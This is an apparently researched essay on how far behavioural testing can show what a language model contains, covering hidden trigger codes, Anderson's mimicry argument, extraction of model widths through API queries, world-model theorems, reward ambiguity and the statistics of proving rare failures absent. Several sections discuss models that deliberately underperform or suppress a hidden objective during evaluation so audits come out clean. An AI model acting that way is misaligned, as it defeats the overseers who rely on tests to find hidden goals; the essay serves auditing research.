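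To prove that a sealed machine is not such a lock, an auditor has to exclude a million codes, because a code that fails rules out only itself. At one code a second, this takes about eleven and a half days. Each further digit adds one state to the lock but multiplies the auditor's work by ten, so excluding every twelve-digit code would take more than 31,000 years. If the machine responds whenever the last six digits typed match its code, the auditor can save time by overlapping codes. Typing 1234567, for example, tests both 123456 and 234567. This reduces the total from six million digits to 1,000,005, but the sequence must still contain all million codes.

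Text allows far more codes than digits do. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-4's vocabulary as about 100,000 tokens, which allows about ten billion codes of two tokens and 10³⁰ of six. A real trigger might be easier to guess than a random code, or might work in many phrasings, but an auditor who tests only a sample can make at most a statistical claim about the inputs left untested.

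Exhaustive testing can finish only if the tester knows a limit on the machine's number of states. Without that limit, a tester who has tried all million six-digit codes can't rule out a seven-digit code. Differences in a machine's outputs can prove that it has at least a certain number of states, but no finite set of outputs can prove that it has no more. The limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a design document, an inspection of the machine's memory or the developer's word, so an auditor who relies on it is no longer using behaviour alone.

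A correct upper limit on a system's number of states may also be too large to be useful. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it could have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. In a language model that has fixed weights and starts each conversation afresh, the text so far acts as the state. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Knowing how a system is built can help an auditor much more than a limit this large.

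### Weak and strong equivalence

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, and they have tried to learn more from outside evidence than the answers alone reveal. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways in which a model can match a mind, which Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. Two systems are weakly equivalent, or behaviourally equivalent, if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm (the step-by-step procedure) and the same functional architecture (the basic operations from which the procedure is built). Richardson and colleagues call this second standard "hard" equivalence and reserve "strong" for a looser likeness between processes, but this section follows Pylyshyn's usage.

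*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes what Pylyshyn called relative complexity evidence, which he took to be the main evidence for choosing between programs that give the same answers. It compares how hard different problems are for a person with how much work they require from a program. For example, one program might multiply 20 by 12 by adding up twenty twelves, while another uses long multiplication. Changing the problem to 40 times 12 roughly doubles the work for the first program but hardly affects the second. An observer could therefore tell them apart by timing them, assuming that each basic step takes about the same time.

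Pylyshyn held that researchers need separate evidence to establish which operations are basic. Under his proposed test, a person's goals and beliefs should not alter a basic operation. If they do alter an operation, it probably consists of further steps that use what the person knows. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that choosing between rival programs also requires evidence from the brain.

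Outside evidence can do more to refute strong equivalence than to establish it. Richardson and colleagues discuss Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. On tasks outside its training, it predicted people's choices better than models designed for those tasks. But slight changes of wording that altered a task's meaning for people did not alter it for the model. Centaur also often still matched people's choices after researchers removed the instructions or made them misleading, which suggests that it did not use what the instructions meant. These behavioural tests count against the claim that Centaur reaches its answers as people do. They also show that its behaviour matched people's only on certain inputs, so it is not even weakly equivalent to people on the wider set of inputs.

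Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Richardson and colleagues caution that this text is at best a partial and unreliable record of the process that produced the answer. An auditor therefore can't read the algorithm directly from it, and has to explain it like any other output.

### What a stopwatch can reveal

Saul Sternberg's memory experiment is a famous attempt to infer an algorithm from response times. People memorised a short list of numbers, then said whether a test number was on it. Their response times rose steadily with the length of the list and were equal for "yes" and "no". Suppose people compare the test number with the listed numbers one at a time, and each comparison takes time *t*. If they always check the whole list of *n* numbers, both answers take *nt*. If they stop at a match, "no" still takes *nt*, but "yes" takes *t*(*n*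 + 1)/2 on average. For a list of five, "yes" would then take 3*t* and "no" 5*t*, but Sternberg found no such gap.

His conclusion that people check the whole list depends on comparisons happening one at a time. But they could all happen at once and share a fixed amount of processing capacity. With five numbers on the list, each comparison would then run at a fifth of full speed, and all five would finish together after 5*t*. Response times would still rise steadily with the length of the list. "Yes" and "no" would still take equally long, even if people answered as soon as they found a match, because no comparison would finish early. The equal times therefore don't prove that people work through the list in order, or that they keep searching after a match.

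The psychologist James Townsend argued in 1974 that serial and parallel processing can be impossible to distinguish from behaviour alone. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) uses his conclusion as one of its examples to support a much more general claim.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

Psychologists at the time disagreed about how the mind stores a visual image. Some thought it uses something like a picture, while others thought it uses propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "this line meets that one at a right angle". Anderson argued that behaviour could not settle the matter, because a representation affects behaviour only through the processes that use it. A change in those processes can therefore make up for a change in the representation, leaving behaviour the same.

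His proof describes a mind as three kinds of process. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, *T*, turns one representation into another, and decoding, *D*, turns a representation into a response. Doing these in order gives *DTE*, where the process on the right happens first. Now let *f* be a translation from this set of representations into a completely different set, with an inverse *f*⁻¹ that translates back. A rival mind can use the new representations with these processes:

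- Its encoding is *fE*, so it stores the translation of whatever the first mind stores.
- Its transformation is *fTf*⁻¹, which translates back, does what the first mind does and translates the result.
- Its decoding is *Df*⁻¹.

The whole sequence is *Df*⁻¹*fTf*⁻¹*fE*. Each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* next to it, which leaves *DTE*, so the two minds respond identically. The matrices *M* and *M*⁻¹ cancelled in the same way in the two adding networks. The argument requires that *f* keep different representations different and that a computer could translate in both directions. It therefore doesn't cover a rival representation that discards a distinction the first mind uses.

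Anderson claimed that the rival theory could match response times too, since its process goes through corresponding steps in the same order. His example was an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, they turn a mental picture of the letter in small steps until it is upright. On a propositional theory, they could store a list of the letter's lines and angles and a number for its tilt, then change that number in equally small steps. Either process takes more steps, and so more time, when the letter is tilted further. Anderson thought that assuming the number changes slowly was no more arbitrary than assuming the picture turns slowly.

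A successful prediction supports a representation only in combination with its processes. Anderson argued that any rigorous prediction depends on assumptions about those processes, in answer to the objection that the picture theory predicted the times while the propositional theory had to be adjusted to fit them. Anderson added that the picture theory often predicts such results only by intuition.

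Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected this conclusion and denied that Anderson's theorem supported it. He criticised the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Noam Chomsky had already argued, more broadly, that a question in the sciences of the mind, as in physics, is not unanswerable just because there could be another theory that nobody has formulated.

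The best support for Hayes-Roth's side comes from limits on speed. The rival mind Anderson imagined has to translate back, transform and translate again in the time the first mind needs for the transformation alone. Anderson assumed that the rival works faster, but he conceded that knowledge of the brain might rule out such assumptions. Some translations are possible in principle but extremely slow. A computer could, for example, store each running total as a list of its prime factors, so that 12 becomes 2, 2, 3. It would then have to factorise the new total after every addition, and there is no known way for ordinary computers to do this quickly when numbers are hundreds of digits long. If a computer updates such totals instantly, it almost certainly doesn't store them only as prime factors. Slow responses are weaker evidence, because any machine can delay its answer.

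Anderson drew a narrower conclusion than the theorem may suggest. He thought parsimony and efficiency might help decide between theories, and that observing the brain directly could in principle settle the matter, though he doubted it would soon. He also stressed that many theories fail to fit the data, and that refuting one refutes every theory equivalent to it. An auditor can likewise use outside tests to rule out whole classes of mechanism.

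### Measuring a model's width from outside

Queries can reveal exact facts about a commercial model's structure if the tester assumes the right architecture. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's language models with the company's permission and recovered each model's hidden width, the number of activations that feed its final layer. The width was 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

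The method relies on how a language model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation of the text. The final layer calculates these scores by multiplying the last hidden activations by a matrix of weights. There are far fewer activations than tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently. In a toy model with three tokens and two hidden activations, the third score might always equal the sum of the first two. Someone who found this relation in every list of scores could infer that they were calculated from only two independent numbers. In the same way, the number of independent directions in which a large model's scores vary reveals its width, which is the number of hidden activations.

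Carlini and colleagues also recovered the final layer's weights for ada and babbage for less than 20 dollars, but only up to a linear transformation, which is the ambiguity that the two adding networks illustrate. They prove that recovering the exact weights from the scores is impossible for the standard design of language model.

The tests measured how many dimensions the model used, which can differ from the number it was built with. GPT-2 small has 768 hidden activations, but the same analysis gave 757 because, according to Carlini and colleagues, the model effectively uses only that many dimensions. The measurement can also be too high. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) points out that an inner layer may compress the information into fewer dimensions and then spread it over more, so that the scores suggest a greater width than the information needs. A developer could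 also inflate the result deliberately. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random numbers to the last activations, with weights too small to affect its predictions noticeably.

The researchers needed more than ordinary text replies to get these results. They used services that let customers see or adjust information about token scores, and OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. Casper and colleagues' scale counts token probabilities as partial internal access, even though any paying customer could once obtain them. An auditor could ask a developer to provide them again.

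Queries can reveal almost everything about some much simpler networks. Carlini and colleagues review earlier attacks that reconstructed nearly exact equivalents of small networks whose only step between layers is to replace negative numbers with zero. Those attacks do not scale to commercial language models, which are far larger and contain components such as attention. Language models also take tokens as inputs, so an attacker cannot make the tiny input changes the attacks need. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their own method beyond the final layer either, because the steps before it are not linear. A model's width gives a rough idea of its size, and changes in its final layer might reveal that a developer has retrained it, but neither shows whether the earlier layers contain a mechanism for refusing requests.

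## Does behaviour reveal a world model, a planner or a goal?

If an agent, meaning a system that acts in an environment to bring something about, is competent at enough tasks, an auditor can calculate an accurate model of its environment from its choices alone. In that sense behaviour can reveal a world model, but it reveals much less about planners and goals. People often use these three parts to explain an agent's success. The planner uses the world model's predictions to choose actions, and the goal determines which results count as success. It is not known whether competence at many tasks also requires a planner, and an agent's choices don't determine its goal without further assumptions.

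### How choices disclose probabilities

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can act intelligently by responding directly to the world, without an internal representation of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works.

The theorem is about an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state. *P* is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. A world model is an estimate of every such *P* to within a stated error. The theorem assumes that these probabilities never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that it has at least two actions and that it can see which state it is in.

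The agent is a policy, a rule that maps what has happened so far and a goal to an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal offers several sequences, any of which will do. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete the steps of a repair in order or find an engineer and report the fault. Two numbers describe how competent the agent is:

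- The goal depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle.
- The failure rate *d* limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *d* times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 80% and *d* is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Suppose a robot stands at the foot of an icy ramp, and each attempt to drive up has a 0.7 chance of reaching the top. An auditor who doesn't know this number asks the robot either to flash a green light and then reach the top at most *k* times in ten attempts, or to flash a red light and then reach the top more than *k* times. The light commits the robot to one alternative. The robot can't control whether an attempt succeeds, so the best it can do is pick the alternative that is more likely to come true.

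| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Perfect robot (*d* = 0) flashes | Robot with *d* = 0.5 flashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | red | red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | red | either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | green | either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | green | green |

A perfect robot switches to green at *k* = 7, so the auditor estimates *P* as 7/10. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would put the estimate between 0.6 and 0.8.

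The general bound follows from the same reasoning. In *N* attempts, the number of successes has a mean of *NP* and a standard deviation of √(*NP*(1 − *P*)). If the agent switches at *k*\*, the chance of *k*\* or more successes must be at least (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*), or the agent would have switched earlier. A standard result, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, limits the chance of a result *t* or more standard deviations above the mean to 1/(1 + *t*²). Together these imply that *k*\* is at most 1/√(1 − *d*) standard deviations above the mean, and the same argument applies below it. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the light takes one, so *N* attempts require a depth of *n* = 2*N* + 1. If *P̂* is the auditor's estimate, then:

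|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 101, which allows 50 attempts, the error is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent, 0.10 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5, and 0.22 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals, because the error shrinks as *n* grows.

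The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If *P* is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at the same depth is 0.014, which is larger than *P*. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with a limited goal depth may not need to learn about unlikely transitions. An auditor checking whether an agent has learned about a one-in-a-hundred accident would therefore need to test it on much deeper goals.

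The auditor also has to know that the agent is competent. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible agent, whose success depends on the probabilities the auditor wants to find. An auditor who built the environment can calculate the best possible success rate and check the agent against it. Anyone else has to assume competence, and that assumption is wrong if the agent deliberately underperforms or if it knows its environment well but plans badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss such knowledge, while a probe of the agent's activations might find it.

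### Recovering a model that was already there

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in any state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then queried the agents with a simpler set of goals and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The average errors included the following:

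| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More training reduced the error at every depth. Beyond a depth of about 50, deeper goals helped little, presumably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' limited experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because the agents did well on average.

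However, the agents in this experiment had explicit world models by design. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and used the estimates to choose its actions. The recovery method had no access to these estimates, so the experiment shows that queries can recover a model from outside. But it doesn't test whether agents acquire a world model when nobody designed them to have one. For those agents, the evidence is the theorem, which applies only if they are competent enough.

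### Agents that need less

The bound is useless for agents that can handle only one sub-goal, because *n* − 1 is then zero. Richens and colleagues prove that no other method could do better if the agent must achieve its goals immediately after its first action. Such an agent needs to know which action has the best chance of success, but not what the chance is. It would press the same button whether the chances were 90% and 20% or 51% and 50%. If two buttons have the same effects, either choice is optimal, whatever the probability of success. The agent's choices therefore put no limit on any single probability, and the agent can be perfect at immediate goals without a world model.

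Other agents pursue one fixed aim over many steps. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much one can learn about an environment from the best policy for a single reward function, which gives each state a score. If all possible environments are equally likely at the start, the policy provides information equal to the number of states multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, in bits. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, which is little compared with a full model of that environment, which consists of 1,900 independent probabilities. Writing down the policy as a list of one action for each state takes the same 46 bits, so all the information in the policy is about the environment. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a world model takes inside an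 agent.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many agents choose partly at random, and few can see everything in their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its light would always do at least half as well as the best possible robot, but its choices would give no information about the ramp.

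Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. "At most seven successes in ten attempts" combines many different sequences, and the agent has to be competent at such combined goals. The auditor can instead ask the robot to choose between two sequences, such as three successes in a row and a single failure. If *P* is 0.7, three successes have a probability of 0.34 and one failure has a probability of 0.30, so a perfect robot chooses the successes. It would choose the failure over four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.24. From these two choices alone, the auditor can infer that *P* is between 0.68 and 0.72.

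The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even for an agent that can't tell any of the states apart. The test goals have no time limit, so a robot that moves at random will eventually return to the ramp and make the required attempts. It needs to know about the environment only to make its first choice, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow progress were penalised.

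It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states. If every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the environment's probabilities, so nobody can recover those probabilities from the policy. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the theorem in another way by assuming that the tester can reset the environment and recreate the same history many times. They conclude that an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model of how its observations change. Such a model predicts what the agent will see next but doesn't necessarily describe the hidden states that cause it.

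### Does a recoverable model count as a component?

If a world model is just predictive information, the theorem proves that a competent agent has one. The recovery method contains no information about the environment, so any accuracy in the recovered model must come from the agent. This is an advantage over probes, which researchers usually train on known facts about the environment. When a probe succeeds, it may be unclear how much of the model came from the agent and how much from the probe.

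Information can follow from a system without being stored in any of its parts. For example, a railway timetable determines the average speed of every train, although no speed is printed in it. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A neural network's activations determine its policy, so the network must encode the model somehow. This doesn't show that the model sits in one layer or that anyone could find it there. Reading it out might require running the whole network on thousands of goals.

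A lookup table can contain accurate information about an environment without ever making a prediction to choose an action. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 thresholds for each combination, a table of 100,000 yes-or-no entries, about 12 kilobytes, could list the first choice for every test goal from a given starting state. A short list of directions would get the agent from each state to any other. For each combination, the table's answers switch from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" at some threshold, and the position of the switch gives the probability of that transition.

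By Cummins's definition, a part has the function of a world model only if its ability to predict helps explain how the agent achieves its goals. The theorem doesn't establish this for any part of an agent. It supports only the weaker claim that the information is present, without showing where it is or whether the agent uses it. The version in the conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), with "need" instead of "contain". Both words are accurate if a world model is information, but "contain" can suggest a separate part, which the proof doesn't establish.

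Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, published as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, has a similar problem. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. A device that always took the same action would satisfy this condition, but it would be odd to call it a model of anything.

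### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

A broader question is whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one. *Agent structure problem* uses the term "pre-formal conjecture" for the claim that such a system probably has an agent's structure, since nobody has yet stated the claim precisely enough to prove it. The page credits Scott Garrabrant with a short post about the idea in 2019. John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, made it better known in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) and offered a bounty for progress. His version is about whether systems that steer distant parts of the world must contain a world model and a search process.

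Alex Altair and colleagues later worked on a more formal version. They take agent structure to mean a world model that updates with observations, a planner that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that ranks those results. They imagine running every possible policy in many environments, discarding those that do badly, and examining what the rest have in common. The environments have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, for example, a policy of following the left-hand wall would always succeed without planning.

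Lookup tables threaten the conjecture because every successful policy has a table that behaves in the same way, so no performance test can exclude the table and keep the original. One response is to limit the length of the policy's description, for example by considering only programs below a certain size. This would exclude complete tables, which soon become enormous, as Shieber's figures for conversation illustrate. A short program that did equally well would have to calculate its actions from something more compact, which might have the structure of an agent. The limit must still allow at least one policy with a real world model and planner, because too strict a limit would exclude every successful policy.

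The hoped-for theorem would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, its running time and how far it falls short of ideal performance. Nobody has yet defined how to measure agent structure. The minimum may also be zero, because a short program could rely on rules of thumb, as the wall-following policy does.

Richens and colleagues' theorem, combined with a limit on the system's size, partly supports the claim that the system uses a world model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs. A goal can be to reach any set of these pairs, so there are about 10³⁰ single-step goals. That is too many to store in a table of any practical size, so a small system that handles them all must compute its answers. It could naturally base the computation on the 2,000 transition probabilities, but the argument doesn't prove that it does.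 An auditor can also test only a tiny sample of the goals and must assume that the system is competent at the rest.

Garrabrant suggested looking for the agent structure in the lookup table's history rather than in the table itself. Writing a successful table may have required an agent, just as Block's conversation machine required programmers. This might rescue the conjecture but would make it less useful to an auditor. If a planner wrote a table and a company then deployed only the table, the deployed system would have no planner to examine or switch off.

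*Behavior versus structure* argues that the distinction matters for safety because agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not continue on others, whereas agent-like structure would produce it more generally. This seems right only as far as the agent's world model is accurate, since a planner with a false model may behave very badly in a new situation. The argument still suggests a useful test, in which an auditor tells a delivery robot that a bridge has closed and checks whether it immediately takes a sensible detour. A robot that had only stored its usual routes would fail. Success would be evidence of planning, but a large enough table of stored routes could also include a detour for that closure.

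### One behaviour, opposite goals

Even if an auditor knew a system had a planner, the system's behaviour would not reveal what it was planning for. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how a machine might infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Their argument applies equally to artificial agents.

We can describe an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* scores each action in each state. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. The observed policy is *p*(*R*). The opposite planner, −*p*, treats every reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Given −*R*, it produces *p*(−(−*R*)), which is the same policy, *p*(*R*). An agent that perfectly maximises *R* therefore acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises −*R*.

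Negating both the reward function and the planner leaves the policy unchanged, because the minus signs cancel, just as the translations did in Anderson's argument about mental images. Any reward function can also fit any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. For example, an assistant that always books the cheapest flight could be maximising a reward for low prices, minimising a reward for high prices, or ignoring its reward.

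| What the reward function favours | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| Spending as little as possible | Chooses the best action for the reward |
| Spending as much as possible | Chooses the worst action for the reward |
| Nothing, since every result scores zero | Books the cheapest flight whatever the reward |
| Whatever action this assistant in fact takes | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |

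Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not rule out the descriptions after the first, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to calculate it in one simple step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last two descriptions in the table come directly from the policy with very little added, so they are close to the simplest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so the second description is about as simple as the first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a description people would find reasonable, with realistic goals and biases, is more complex than the contrived ones.

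This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument isn't fully rigorous. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the reasonable account had the shortest description. They rely on the idea of a "reasonable" language, which nobody has defined precisely.

The descriptions all predict the same bookings, but the choice between them matters to someone who wants to change the system or reuse its goal. If a developer replaced the planner with a more competent one, an assistant with the first reward function would still save money, but one with the second would start buying the most expensive tickets. A developer therefore can't tell from an agent's present behaviour alone what it would do with greater abilities.

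### What several environments can settle

Watching an agent in more than one environment can remove some of the ambiguity. If the cheapest flight has always also been the earliest, the assistant might be minimising cost or departure time. An auditor can find out which by offering it a cheap evening flight and an expensive morning one. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that if an agent always acts optimally, its policies across all possible environments determine its reward function, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every score or adding the same constant to each.

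The condition that the agent acts optimally is essential. An assistant whose goal is to spend as much as possible, but which always chooses the worst action for that goal, would also take the cheap evening flight. It would act the same as the money-saving assistant in every environment, so more tests could not distinguish them. To rule it out, an auditor has to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goals.

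Researchers often assume that agents make mistakes at random, and that worse mistakes are less likely. In one version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value, so an action worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely. This is enough to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal from one that works against it. But it can lead researchers to mistake systematic errors for preferences. If the assistant keeps booking tickets with high baggage fees, they may infer that it doesn't care about the total cost, when it actually overlooks the fees. Other researchers have inferred preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, but their results depend on which biases they chose to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points "normative assumptions" and argue that observation alone can't supply them. They add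 that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share some of these assumptions.

The world-model theorem also needs more than observed behaviour. Richens and colleagues say that any two of the environment, the goal and the policy can help to determine the third. Their method recovers the environment from the policy and known goals, while the methods that Armstrong and Mindermann criticise recover the goal from the policy and a known environment. Both approaches also need an assumption about the system's competence. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective knows neither the goal nor what the system has learned about its environment, unless researchers planted the objective.

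Some theorems in decision theory recover beliefs and goals together. Leonard Savage published the best known in 1954. It assumes that an agent's preferences are consistent in several demanding ways, and proves that the agent's choices are then the best available under a unique set of beliefs and values. Richens and colleagues object that current AI systems don't meet these conditions, and that such theorems don't show whether an agent has learned how its environment works. They point out that one might fit a world model and a set of values even to a policy that picks every action at random. Such a fit could describe the system's behaviour accurately, although nothing inside the system represents a goal.

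## Can testing show that a dangerous property is absent?

Testing can show that a dangerous behaviour is rare under stated conditions, but it can almost never show that the behaviour is absent. A single harmful answer proves that a model can give it, whereas proving absence requires a bound that covers every relevant input. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so testers take a sample and calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

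### The rule of three

If a model fails each test independently with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so passing all 100 is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate.

By convention, a tester rules out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

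*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model shows no failures in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A limit of 1% requires about 300 tests, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such test series would show no failures. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

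Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a billion queries would then produce about a thousand failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in public use process billions a day.

The rule also requires the tests to be independent and drawn from the conditions in which the model will be used. A thousand rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than one test, because a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. A sample of ordinary customers' requests gives almost no information about how the model responds to determined attackers.

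### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers met this problem decades ago in software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. With one copy on test, the first failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

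The amount of testing needed depends on how many inputs the system handles as well as how long it runs. Butler and Finelli's figures assume ten inputs a second, tested no faster than in real use. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. An AI system that decides once a month whether to close a factory for repairs might therefore be testable to a very high standard, provided testers can simulate its inputs faithfully. A popular chat service is more like the flight computer because it receives inputs far more often, so it would need much more testing to meet the same standard.

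Redundancy gets round the problem only if the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli report an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same concern applies to a language model with a separate filter. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the pair misses one in a million only if their errors are unrelated, and a well-disguised request may get past both.

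Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester may conclude from a perfect record. They started from a state of near-complete ignorance about the failure rate. After a time *t*₀ without failure, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is then:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 hours without one is only 50%. The tester can be 95% confident that the next 53 hours will be free of failures, but not any longer period. To be 95% confident that the next billion requests will contain no failure, the tester needs 19 billion tests without one.

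A tester who starts with more knowledge can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence in that conclusion then comes from the prior knowledge rather than the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but who can test it for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe this before testing starts. A developer's past success could provide such confidence. If a method has worked in all *n* of its previous uses and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten good products out of ten, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next is bad, even if it is of the same kind as the earlier ones.

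Littlewood and Strigini observe that repairing software can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repaired software is to run it for a long time again. The same problem affects AI developers, who often respond to a failure by training the model further. This training changes weights that many other answers depend on, so the earlier version's successful tests are only indirect evidence about the new version.

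Despite this, engineers still use statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends it, with the caveat that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How reassuring are fifty clean tests?

An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually wants to know the probability that the model has one, given the test results, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Suppose the auditor starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a model without a hidden objective passes every test, and a model with one passes each test with probability 0.9. The model with the hidden objective then passes 50 independent tests with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If the audited model passes all 50, the auditor multiplies the starting odds by 0.005, which leaves a probability of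 about 0.06% that it has a hidden objective.

This impressive result depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.9.

| Chance that a model with the property passes one test | Probability of the property after 50 clean tests | After 5,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.06% | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 6.3% | practically zero |
| 0.999 | 9.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If a model with the property always passes, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the property is there, so the probability that the model has it stays at 10% however long testing goes on. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their case in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* on the fact that a model that suppresses a property during evaluation can leave the same record as a model that never had it.

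In practice, the auditor won't know which row applies. Suppose the initial 10% is split equally between models that slip one time in ten and models that never slip. Fifty clean tests practically rule out the first group, and the total falls to about 5.3%. It stays there however many more tests are run, because models that never slip would pass them too. To lower it further, the auditor needs a different kind of evidence or a good reason to think that perfect concealment is unlikely.

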